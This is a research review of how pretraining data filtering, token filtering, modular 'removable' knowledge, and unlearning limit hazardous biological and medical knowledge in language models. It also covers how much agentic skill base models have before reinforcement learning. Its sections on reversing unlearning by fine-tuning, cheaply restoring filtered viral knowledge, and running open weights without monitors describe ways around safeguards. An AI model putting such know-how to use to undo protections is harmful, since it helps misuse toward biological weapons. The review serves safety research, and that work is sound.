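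The same calculation puts the two experiments on one scale. The Deep Ignorance figures below are for the models trained with the blocklist in pretraining and both filtering steps in mid-training. The row for all questions most closely matches Anthropic's test, which did not screen out guessable questions.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the score above chance |
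|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, WMDP | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | 33% |
| Deep Ignorance, all WMDP-Bio questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 11.6 | 42% |
| Deep Ignorance, guessable questions removed | 43.0% | 34.0% | 9.0 | 50% |
| Deep Ignorance, completion | 36.3% | 26.8% | 9.6 | 84% |

The effect in Deep Ignorance was four times as large as Anthropic's in points, but the two are much closer as a share of what the unfiltered model knew, at 42% and 33%. Several things could explain the remaining difference. Anthropic's filter covered more kinds of weapon, and the company chose a threshold that did no significant harm to other abilities. Deep Ignorance built its blocklist and classifier from the same collection of papers that supplied the exam questions, an advantage a developer would usually lack.

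Anthropic's work on classifiers shows how easily a filter can fail. The company tested six ways to detect hazardous text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written instructions, did best on a set of artificial documents, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94. But when the team used both in sequence to filter real pretraining data, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The published result came from filtering with the small model alone. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents for a classifier's test score to reliably predict how much knowledge its filter will remove. So when a filter has little effect, the knowledge may still have come from documents in the corpus that the filter missed.

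### Filtering tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even when only one paragraph of a long article is hazardous. Short passages can teach a model a surprising amount. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from scraps of French in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

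A classifier estimated, for each token in context, whether it belonged to medicine. The labels were then used for either loss masking or removal. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it, but this leaves gaps in the surrounding text. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology than models trained with document filtering, so they kept more useful knowledge for the same effect.

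Rathi and Radford measure the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown: the compute used to train the filtered model, divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was over 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering.

The slowdown grew with model size, from the smallest models of 61 million weights upwards. A simple model of scaling shows why. Loss tends to fall as a power of compute. If the unfiltered loss is aC^(−α), the filtered loss is bC^(−β) and β is smaller than α, then setting the two losses equal gives

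C/C′ = (b/a)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α).

The exponent of C is positive, so the slowdown rises with compute. If β were half of α, for example, 100 times as much compute would make the slowdown 10 times as large. But the filtered model's loss also falls as C grows, so a larger filtered model is better at medicine than a smaller one, even though it is further behind its unfiltered counterpart. The trend suits a developer who wants a wide gap between a restricted and an unrestricted model, but it is less reassuring if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability.

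Rathi and Radford also found that, after filtering, their largest models scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, but neither filtering method caused a visible loss in other sciences or the humanities. The filtered models' written answers to common health questions were often nonsense, such as a claim that bone cysts are a kind of bacteria. The token-removal model still learned to refuse medical questions, and did so about twice as often as the unfiltered model after the same refusal training. The document-filtered model was poor at learning which questions to refuse, and also refused many harmless requests.

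### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering the pretraining data produces one model with one fixed set of knowledge, which is why Anthropic now calls it a "blunt instrument" in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Giving a vaccine laboratory knowledge that is withheld from the general public would require training separate models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which is intended to achieve the same result with one training run. AE Studio, a company, did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

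GRAM adds a module for each hazardous subject, made up of a small group of extra neurons in every layer of the network. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next token, but the resulting update goes mainly to the module, and the general weights are sometimes frozen. General text updates the general weights as usual, with a random module occasionally active so that the model works equally well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module from a public version and keep it in a version for a trusted laboratory. Each module can be kept or deleted separately, so four modules give 16 possible versions.

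The method also helps show where knowledge comes from, because the model trains on the whole corpus but the designers control which weights learn from which text. Deleting the virology module hurt the model's virology performance about as much as leaving the virology texts out of training. This suggests that the model could not pick up virology from general text, since deleting the module would have done little damage if it could.

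Roland and colleagues showed this first with children's stories sorted by topic, then with a model of 800 million weights trained on 16 billion tokens of general text. They added about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. They measured the compute ratio, which is roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown. A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts a subject's text as well as the unfiltered model did halfway through training. On this measure, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering, and performance on general text stayed near that of the unfiltered model.

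The team then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with virology and the other special subjects held at 1% of the general data. GRAM matched filtering at every size, and the gap on deleted subjects widened as the models grew. As with token filtering, however, Roland and colleagues note that larger models were still better in absolute terms than smaller ones at the subjects they were meant to lack.

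GRAM did better than filtering when labels were removed from half of the data. A filter treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the model learns from it. GRAM trains on unlabelled text with all modules active, and much of the virology still ends up in the virology module. This may matter in practice because real corpora contain many unlabelled documents. But the labels in the experiment were missing at random, whereas a real classifier is likely to consistently miss certain kinds of document. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model.

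### Why unlearning is easily reversed

Training on everything and removing the hazardous knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning, would be cheaper than training on filtered data. Several unlearning methods look successful at first. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking, which trains small add-on weights so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual pattern of activity inside the network, while other text still does. With an extra round of adversarial training, their unfiltered model scored 27.4% on multiple choice and 24.4% on completion. On those scores alone, it seemed to have no more hazardous knowledge than the filtered models.

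A small amount of fine-tuning on the WMDP papers brought a circuit-broken model back to the level of the unfiltered one. Even fine-tuning on general Wikipedia articles undid most of the protection. Those articles could hardly have taught the model specialist virology, so the knowledge must have been in the weights throughout. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if they had nothing to recover.

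Other unlearning methods failed similarly. Rathi and Radford tried RMU, which trains a model to produce random internal activity when it reads text on the unwanted subject. The model's loss on medical text dropped steeply as soon as they began fine-tuning it. Roland and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought a model treated with a third method, MaxEnt, almost back to the level of the unfiltered model. The effects of filtering and GRAM largely survived fine-tuning.

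This is probably because unlearning changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities. An attacker only has to remove the wrapper, which takes far fewer examples than teaching the model a subject from scratch.

The size of filtering's advantage depends on the method and the measure. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token removal as to undo RMU, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering. The second figure is far below the tenfold advantage reported in Deep Ignorance. The two teams studied different subjects and used different unlearning methods, and one measured loss while the other measured exam scores, so neither figure is a general estimate.

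Active suppression can last longer if it happens during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models on a filtered corpus and regularly interrupted training with updates that raised the loss on medical text. To reach an unfiltered model's loss, a model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone. Reversing the usual update is a common unlearning method, so much of the difference seems to come from applying it during pretraining.

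### What the tests miss

None of these experiments measured practical help with a weapon. WMDP-Bio tests whether a model can pick out a fact. Someone trying to make a biological agent would also need to plan experiments, work out why one failed, and learn manual skills that papers seldom describe. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that practical help may require a model to interpret images and use tools, which their tests did not cover. Their models had no post-training and could not follow instructions, so they could hardly have tested for such help.

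Next-token loss is an even less direct measure of how much practical help a model could give. It averages over every token in a text, and most of the tokens in a virology paper are ordinary English, statistics or standard terminology. A model could have a low loss while lacking the two or three facts that matter most, or a high loss because it doesn't know the jargon. The filters can also miss relevant text. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for text about medicine, but some text may improve a model's medical ability without mentioning medicine. A general guide to designing experiments, for example, would pass through any of these filters.

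The small size of the models tested is another limit. Even the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model scored 43% on the 868 harder questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more data, scored 65%. Today's frontier models are much more capable than either. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend in favour of filtering could reverse in large enough models, which might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt.

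The evidence is also mostly about biology and medicine. Anthropic notes that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Hacking is a plausible example, since it draws on the same programming skill that developers work hardest to improve. Only the GRAM experiments included cybersecurity, and they measured how well a model predicts text about it, not whether the model can break into a network.

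## Can a model regain hazardous knowledge that was kept out of pretraining?

A filtered model can gain the missing knowledge in four ways. Someone can train it on the missing material later, or the model can look the material up during use. It may work out the missing facts from the ordinary science left in its training data. And if the filter let some hazardous text through, the model may have learned from that. Experiments have shown that later training and lookup both work. There is less evidence on the other two, and it comes from models much smaller than the commercial ones.

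### Training on the missing material

Fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers left the filtered Deep Ignorance models well short of the unfiltered one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) found almost complete recovery in a different kind of model, which learns from sequences of amino acids instead of text. Protein language models are trained to fill in hidden amino acids, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Some developers of biological models already filter their data. ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins, and the developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

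The researchers trained ESM-2 models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each. They compared unfiltered data with four filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8%. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and hardly changed their predictions for other proteins. In the models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but reduced performance on viral sequences by only 1.6 times as much.

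The damage also varied by virus family. Removing all viral proteins from the largest model's data lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 on average. The drop was 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but only 0.018 for the influenza family. Performance on retroviruses had the most room to fall because the unfiltered models predicted their sequences better than those of any other family.

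The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences it had removed. Even the largest model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU, which cost $47 to $79. Its predictions for other proteins probably became slightly worse, as those of the 650-million-weight models did.

The data probably explains most of the difference from the text results. Public databases hold the viral sequences, labelled by virus, so the attack could train on the excluded sequences themselves. It also used up to 1.3 billion tokens, over four times as many as the Deep Ignorance attack. Proteins in one virus family share patterns, so training on some of them helps a model predict the rest. A laboratory fact may appear in only one or two papers, and learning it does little to help a model learn other facts.

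The two results are much closer when compared in dollars. The protein researchers estimate that one fine-tuning run on a Deep Ignorance model would cost about $50, if the attacker already had suitable data. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear how much the need to obtain training data would hold an attacker back. O'Brien and colleagues called filtering resistant because it withstood far more fine-tuning than other safeguards, while the protein researchers asked whether a determined person could afford to undo it.

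It is also unclear whether the attack becomes harder as models grow. Recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations each) for the protein model with 650 million weights and 14 to 24 for the one with 3 billion. But the larger model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token, which is enough to explain the rise. As a share of pretraining, larger protein models needed more fine-tuning, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger text models needed less. The two shares aren't comparable, because the larger text models had more pretraining data, while the protein models all had the same amount.

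### Looking it up

The filtered Deep Ignorance models could still use hazardous information that appeared in their prompts. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues played down this risk, arguing that a person with a search engine could find the same material without a model. By autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien had publicly changed position, writing that the argument belonged to the era of chatbots. O'Brien can program but still gets enormous help from a group of Claude agents that run experiments around the clock. Similarly, someone planning an attack might be able to find every relevant paper and still benefit greatly from an agent that reads them and plans the work.

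Tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 support the later view. In the model's system card, a document on its capabilities and risks, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4, with safeguards removed and research tools available, scored 63%. Every participant still made critical errors. Both groups could search the web, so the model contributed something that ordinary searching did not. The trial can't show how much of that came from stored knowledge rather than skill at finding and organising information.

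According to the same document, models could score very highly on some computational biology tasks by finding the answer in the literature or recalling it from pretraining, without doing the analysis. Anthropic treated this as a flaw in the test, because it wanted to measure work on new pathogens. The company also gives its models search tools in most tests of weapons knowledge. A filter that only removed facts from a model's memory might therefore change the results very little, because the models could look them up.

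### Working it out from what remains

Scientists worked out the hazardous facts in the literature from more basic knowledge, so a capable enough model could in principle do the same. Casper and colleagues list this among the open problems and cite studies in which language models inferred facts that no single document stated from hints scattered across their training data. Nobody has a theory that predicts when text that passes a filter will produce a dangerous ability, or how much of that text it would take. Casper and colleagues call for experiments on realistic data at several model sizes.

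Existing experiments suggest that whether a model can regain filtered knowledge depends on how closely the remaining data resemble what the filter removed. Roland and colleagues set aside four topics in a collection of children's stories and trained each filtered model on data that excluded at least three of them. A model that had seen no stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did after 65% of its training. Children's stories share most of their vocabulary and many of their plots, so this result is unsurprising.

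Proteins are a harder case, and the models generalized less to the withheld data. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, scores on mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for a model trained without any viral proteins. General knowledge of proteins therefore carried over to viruses to some extent.

The team found more carry-over when it fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-weight model on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins, which none of its filters would have removed. The model's average score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model improved with the same training too, and remained 0.091 ahead. Knowledge of one virus family, by contrast, did little to make up for missing data on another. When a filter removed only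 some families, the models became worse mostly at those.

Specific facts seem harder still to infer. The filtered Deep Ignorance models kept nearly all of their ordinary biology knowledge but scored at about chance when they had to recall hazardous details. However, none of these experiments used a model trained to reason at length before answering, which is the kind most likely to infer missing knowledge.

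The gap between filtered and unfiltered protein models widened with size, as it did in the experiments on text. But the filtered models also improved with size, so a large enough one might still reach a dangerous level of ability.

### Gaps in the filter

Every classifier misses some text, and Rathi and Radford measured how much classifier errors weaken filtering. Their best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time. They added errors by flipping some of its decisions at random, then trained models on the resulting data. At low error rates, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective.

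A developer can compensate by removing more text. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. With enough scale, the stricter filters separated medicine from other subjects better, because larger models could learn the other subjects from the remaining text. The stricter filters also made the models worse in all subjects, which a commercial developer may not want to accept.

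Good labels will also be harder to get for the most capable models. Rathi and Radford took their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but the developer of a leading model may have no stronger model to get labels from. Casper and colleagues add that web text comes in many languages and that a mistake in the filter may become apparent only after a long training run. They also suggest that larger models may need stricter filtering because they learn more from each example. If so, the same number of missed documents would do more harm in a frontier model than in any model tested so far.

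### Wei's account and O'Brien's reply

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X in early 2026 why the company had decided against relying on data filtering to prevent misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only information directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei wrote that more research could have improved those results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful for science. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering data relevant to that ability too, but this didn't give enough assurance against misuse. The company preferred Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and responses, which it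 can update when someone finds a way around them.

Wei gave no figures, but an experiment Anthropic published in 2025 is at least consistent with the account, since filtering lowered the hazardous-knowledge score by only 2.9 points. Chen and colleagues also found in that experiment that filtering too aggressively mainly weakened the model in ordinary chemistry and biology.

O'Brien replied that the account lacked details that an outsider would need to judge it. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a multi-step filter, how much harmless knowledge the models had lost, and whether the company had tried to restore it with further training on safe data. O'Brien also asked what had replaced the removed documents, because in the Deep Ignorance work, extra general biology had prevented most of the loss of benign knowledge. Wei had not said whether the tests were textbook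 questions or long tasks designed by experts, or whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

The two positions may be compatible, because they rest on different standards. Deep Ignorance showed that filtering can push a small model's scores on factual questions close to chance. Anthropic wanted assurance that a far more capable model, with tools, would not really help someone make a weapon, and a filter that meets the first standard could still fall short of this one.

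O'Brien suggested a way to avoid much of the harm that filtering does to science. A developer would pretrain and mid-train one base model on filtered data, then make two versions of it. The general version would go straight to post-training and serve more than 99% of users. The restricted version would get further pretraining on the removed documents before post-training, and only registered users such as biologists could use it. The restricted version would therefore gain hazardous knowledge late in training, even though the documents came from the original corpus.

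There is some evidence that this would work. Roland and colleagues trained a filtered base model with 800 million weights, then gave it separate small add-ons for virology, cybersecurity and two other subjects. It did about as well as models trained from scratch on the corresponding data, but was much less effective at keeping a subject out when some of the data was unlabeled. Rathi and Radford also think a developer could restore removed material fairly efficiently. The approach relies on a filtered model still being able to learn the missing subject, which is also what makes filtered open-weight models vulnerable.

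Wei's point about tools is harder to answer. If a model that knows nothing about weapons can look everything up, the developer needs a monitor to stop it, and a good enough monitor would seem to make filtering unnecessary. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering and monitoring still work better together, because a model without the background knowledge has to reason more about the subject in writing, which gives the monitor more to detect. The combination only helps developers who keep control of their models, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the monitor.

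### Filtering in released models

Anthropic's own documents don't indicate that it relied on filtering for Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists classifiers, monitoring, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, rapid fixes and controlled access for vetted users, but not pretraining filtering. Some people have claimed online that Anthropic filtered weapons data for Opus 4 and still failed to bring the model below the threshold. The list neither supports nor disproves this claim because it covers only deployment safeguards.

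The company was most worried about long, repeated assistance with a difficult process. Its protections were not meant to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, although they often do. The published filtering experiments, however, mostly measured recall of single facts.

For the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". It is unclear whether these removed hazardous material, such as virology, or only low-quality text such as spam. Whatever it filtered, Anthropic still treated the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, a category for help with chemical and biological weapons, and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5.

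Other developers have filtered their data, with unclear results. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They caution that success may depend on details of the filter, and that developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much compute they used to filter it.

### Models that can search and reason

The filtering experiments give good evidence that a model's ability to recall specialist facts from memory comes from the pretraining corpus. The corpus matters much less for a model with a web browser, which can open a virology paper online even if the developer removed it from the training data. Pretraining would still matter, because it teaches the model to read a technical paper and work out which results are relevant. But the model learns those skills from ordinary science too, so a developer can't filter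 them out without making the model useless for research.

Researchers could measure how much stored knowledge still matters when a model can search by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tools and the same long task, then comparing the results. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. They think stored knowledge may well help, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field. If the same is true of models, filtering would make a model with search tools slower and less reliable at a dangerous task, but would not prevent it from attempting one.

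## How much agentic skill is present before reinforcement learning begins?

Much of a model's agentic skill, such as the ability to search the web or work through a long plan, is in place before reinforcement learning starts. The best base models fix over a third of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt, with no post-training. A good part of this ability seems to come from further next-token prediction on records of agents at work. The evidence covers software repair and web research but not hacking, which also depends on agentic skill.

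### Running a base model as an agent

The main evidence is the October 2026 study in which Qin and colleagues had base models continue an agent's session as plain text, without changing the models' weights. They call the method ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation). The model writes a short passage of thinking and then a command between two tags. The software stops the model there, runs the command, adds the output to the text and lets the model continue. A session ends when the model submits its fix, gets stuck in a loop or reaches 30 steps.

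The borrowed opening is three steps long, usually spent exploring the code, and comes from a post-trained model (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7). Longer openings sometimes revealed part of the fix. If the model being tested submits before editing any source file, the software reminds it once that a fix needs an edit. If it keeps repeating a command, the software suggests once that it try something else. A second failure of the same kind ends the session.

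The three opening steps help, but most of the successes don't depend on them. On a sample of 100 tasks, the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 solved 33% and 42% with the steps, and 24% and 28% without them. The layout of the document mattered more. When Qin and colleagues put the whole session into JSON, a rigid data format, the Qwen model's score fell from 33% to 4.33%. A safety evaluator who tested a base model in the wrong format could underestimate its skill by a factor of seven.

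The models could have looked up the published fixes online. Qin and colleagues checked 24,000 sessions and found that only 0.6% tried to reach the network, and 0.07% seemed to be looking for a solution. The check doesn't rule out that the models had memorised fixes in training.

The table gives results for six base models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The last column gives results for four of them in ordinary agent software, after Qin and colleagues gave each the same light fine-tuning, on 70,000 examples and without RL.

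| Model | Base: one attempt | Base: any of eight attempts | Base: tasks solved all eight times | After light fine-tuning: one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70% | 59.40% | 82 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% | 56.20% | 67 | 37.47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 46.60% | 16 | 24.60% |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97% | 41.40% | 4 | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38% | 24.20% | 0 | 19.60% |
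| Gemma 4 26B | 7.12% | 23.00% | 0 | 18.70% |

The stronger Qwen models gained only about three points from fine-tuning, so ASAP had already brought out most of the skill that light fine-tuning could. The two weakest models gained about 12 points, and after fine-tuning they solved more tasks in three attempts (about 32%) than they had in eight as base models. The fine-tuning examples either taught them something new or removed obstacles that ASAP had left in place.

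After identical fine-tuning, Qwen3-30B-A3B still scored 18 points lower than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer model of similar size. Most of that gap presumably comes from differences in how Alibaba built and trained the two base models.

### What each stage added

To find out when agentic skill appears, Qin and colleagues tested checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model they had trained. Training began with general pretraining using a context window of 8,000 tokens. The table shows the next four stages, all before post-training.

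| Stage | New in this stage | Context window | Bugs fixed on one attempt, end of stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cleaner text, questions and answers, instructions; falling learning rate | 8,000 | 10.15% |
| 3 | Agent trajectories; longer context | 32,000 | 27.30% |
| 4 | Longer context; trajectories continue | 128,000 | 29.95% |
| 5 | Longer context; trajectories continue | 256,000 | 30.65% |

By the end of stage 2 the model could fix one bug in ten, although its data had contained no agent trajectories. It may have learned some of this from ordinary web text, which includes command-line logs and discussions of bugs. Agentic skill was still growing late in general pretraining. In the last third of stage 1, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.23 points, while the average on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding rose by 0.25. In the last third of stage 3, the gap was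 even larger, with rises of 4.35 and 0.09 points. A developer who followed only the conventional tests would have thought the model had stopped improving.

Qin and colleagues then examined 4,000 sessions per checkpoint to see which behaviours had changed. During stage 2, the model mainly learned the format. The share of turns that the software could parse rose from 88.81% to 99.41%, and the share of valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%. But only 36.33% of sessions produced a patch (a set of code changes) that the software could apply.

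Stage 3 led the model to edit source files on its own more often, run tests in 65.64% of sessions, and get stuck in loops less often. The rate of usable patches rose to 63.88%.

About 28% of usable patches fixed the bug at the end of stage 2 (10.15 divided by 36.33), and about 43% did at the end of stage 3. If the model had produced more usable patches but the share that fixed the bug had stayed at 28%, its score would have reached about 18%, so roughly nine points of the gain came from better patches.

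### Trajectories or a longer context?

Stage 3 introduced both trajectories and the longer context, so either could explain the jump. Qin and colleagues tested the stage 2 model on sessions longer than 8,000 tokens using YaRN, a method that lets a model handle text longer than it was trained on. The stage 2 model could therefore read long sessions, but probably not as well as a model trained on them.

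A clean experiment would start from the stage 2 checkpoint and train four versions of stage 3 on the same number of tokens. Let s₀₀ be the score with a short context and no trajectories, s₁₀ the score with a long context only, s₀₁ with trajectories only, and s₁₁ with both. Then

effect of long context alone = s₁₀ − s₀₀

effect of trajectories alone = s₀₁ − s₀₀

extra effect of having both = s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀.

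The existing run supplies only s₁₁, which is 27.30. The stage 2 score of 10.15 only approximates s₀₀, because the s₀₀ version would have had a further stage of ordinary training, which was still helping a little. The version with trajectories and a short context would also be awkward to build. The developer would have to cut long sessions into pieces, and many of the cuts would separate an early observation from the later correction that depended on it. The extra effect of having both trajectories and a long context could therefore be large, in which case there is no good way to say which one caused the improvement.

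### What a long context gives an agent

An agent's session grows with every step, because the software adds each command and its output to the text the model reads next. In ASAP, a single output can run to 100,000 characters, which is very roughly 25,000 tokens, or three times the whole context of the stage 2 model. *REDSearcher* (2026), which describes an open agent for long web searches, explains that when the context fills up, the software may have to drop the earliest steps, and the agent then loses track of the conditions the answer has to meet.

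Agents do seem to perform better with more steps and a longer context. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025) found that the score of Alibaba's web research agent on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, rose steadily with both. The team also ran the same RL with context limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens, and the model with the 64,000-token limit earned the highest reward. However, the comparison favoured that model, because the team had used a 64,000-token model to choose problems of suitable difficulty, and some of those problems needed more than 32,000 tokens to solve. The model with the 32,000-token limit learned to finish in fewer tokens.

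Software can partly compensate for a short context. In one of the Tongyi agent's modes, the model sees only the question, its latest action and result, and a running report that it rewrites at each step before choosing what to do next. *REDSearcher* uses a cruder method, in which the software deletes the history when the context is nearly full and the agent starts again from the question. A short context is therefore a poor safeguard against long autonomous tasks, though the Tongyi team still found 128,000 tokens too few for the most complex ones.

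A long context also does little for a model that hasn't been trained to use it. Stages 4 and 5 of training Qin and colleagues' model multiplied the context by eight but added only 3.35 points. The small gain may partly reflect the benchmark, whose sessions of at most 30 steps seldom need 256,000 tokens.

### Removing agentic mid-training

Two other projects removed the agentic part of mid-training and compared the finished models. Each also provides evidence on one half of the question about trajectories and context.

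*Youtu-LLM* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model, with 1.96 billion weights, from the same Tencent laboratory as ASAP. Its developers first extended the context to 128,000 tokens and added trajectories only in the next stage, which used 340 billion tokens, about 60% of them trajectories. They then applied the same post-training to versions of the model with and without that stage. Both versions had the long context, so it can't explain the difference between them.

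Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, trained the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 300 billion tokens of agent data to make a web research agent, AgentFounder. They compared it with the original base model after three different courses of supervised fine-tuning, without RL. In the table, GAIA is a set of practical questions that require tools, and BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly.

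| Test | Without agentic mid-training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Youtu-LLM, SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Youtu-LLM, SWE-bench Verified, any of eight attempts | 26.2% | 33.4% |
| Youtu-LLM, GAIA | 31.1% | 33.9% |
| Youtu-LLM, BFCL | 59.3% | 58.0% |
| AgentFounder, BrowseComp, fine-tuning course A | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| AgentFounder, BrowseComp, fine-tuning course B | 28.6% | 39.9% |
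| AgentFounder, BrowseComp, fine-tuning course C | 24.5% | 38.8% |

The extra stage helped in both projects, and it did more than make Youtu-LLM reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. Youtu-LLM scored higher on SWE-bench Verified with the stage than without it, by 5.3 points with one attempt and 7.2 points with eight. If the stage had only made occasional successes more frequent, the gap should have narrowed with more attempts.

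Later training also added a great deal of agentic skill. Without the stage, Youtu-LLM still reached 70% of the full model's score on SWE-bench Verified, and its fine-tuning data included some agent trajectories. Its RL probably contributed little directly, because the tasks Lu and colleagues describe were mathematics, programming exercises, instruction following and safety. AgentFounder shows the effect of fine-tuning even more clearly. A general-purpose model from the same Qwen family, given tools, scored 0.5% on BrowseComp. The base model scored between 24.5% and 28.6% after fine-tuning on agent data without any special mid-training. Mid-training added another 4.5 to 14.3 points, depending on the fine-tuning course.

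Neither comparison perfectly isolates the effect of trajectories. The version of Youtu-LLM without the stage had trained on 340 billion fewer tokens and had not had the final reduction of the learning rate, which often improves a model regardless of the data. The next section describes a study that holds total compute fixed. In a smaller test, Lu and colleagues started from a baseline with a 128,000-token context and added trajectories from coding tasks. The average score on questions about setting up software rose from 20.4% to 39.3%. These were mostly multiple-choice questions and single commands, so the result is better evidence of knowing the right next step than of being able to finish a job.

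To test the effect of context length, Su and colleagues trained two models on the same amount of agent data, 50 billion tokens. One trained only at a context of 32,000 tokens, which cut some of the longer examples short. The other had a second stage at 128,000 tokens, which fit those examples in full, and it scored 4.1 points higher on BrowseComp and 2.9 points higher on GAIA. A longer context thus helps even when both models train on trajectories. Trajectories likewise helped Youtu-LLM when both versions had a long context. Lu and colleagues report that trajectories helped more when added after the context extension than before it. These results don't show how the 17 points in Qin and colleagues' model divide between context length and trajectories, but they make it unlikely that either explains all of them.

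The agent data need not consist of complete sessions. Much of AgentFounder's came from a language model that wrote a plan and a first action for a question without carrying them out. Training on this kind of data and worked reasoning from supplied facts alone raised the BrowseComp score from 26.9% to 31.4%. Mixing in rewritten trajectories, with the total still at 50 billion tokens, left the score at 31.4% but improved it on the Chinese version of the test.

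AgentFounder's average score over several benchmarks, with three attempts per question, rose from 54.2% to 62.2% over 315 billion tokens of training, and nearly half of that rise came in the first 15 billion. A developer can therefore noticeably change a model's agentic skill with a very small amount of data compared with the amount used in pretraining.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

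Full post-training still makes a large difference. Qin and colleagues compared two of their base models with the post-trained versions that the developers released.

| Behaviour on SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: base | Post-trained | MiMo-V2.5: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug on one attempt | 34.23% | 49.40% | 37.70% | 74.00% |
| Runs tests | 85.90% | 96.80% | 76.80% | 99.77% |
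| Makes a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.80% | 63.78% | 28.28% | 57.27% |
| Explicitly submits a solution | 20.57% | 52.17% | 26.81% | 89.02% |
| Ends with an empty patch | 22.63% | 13.04% | 34.67% | 1.60% |

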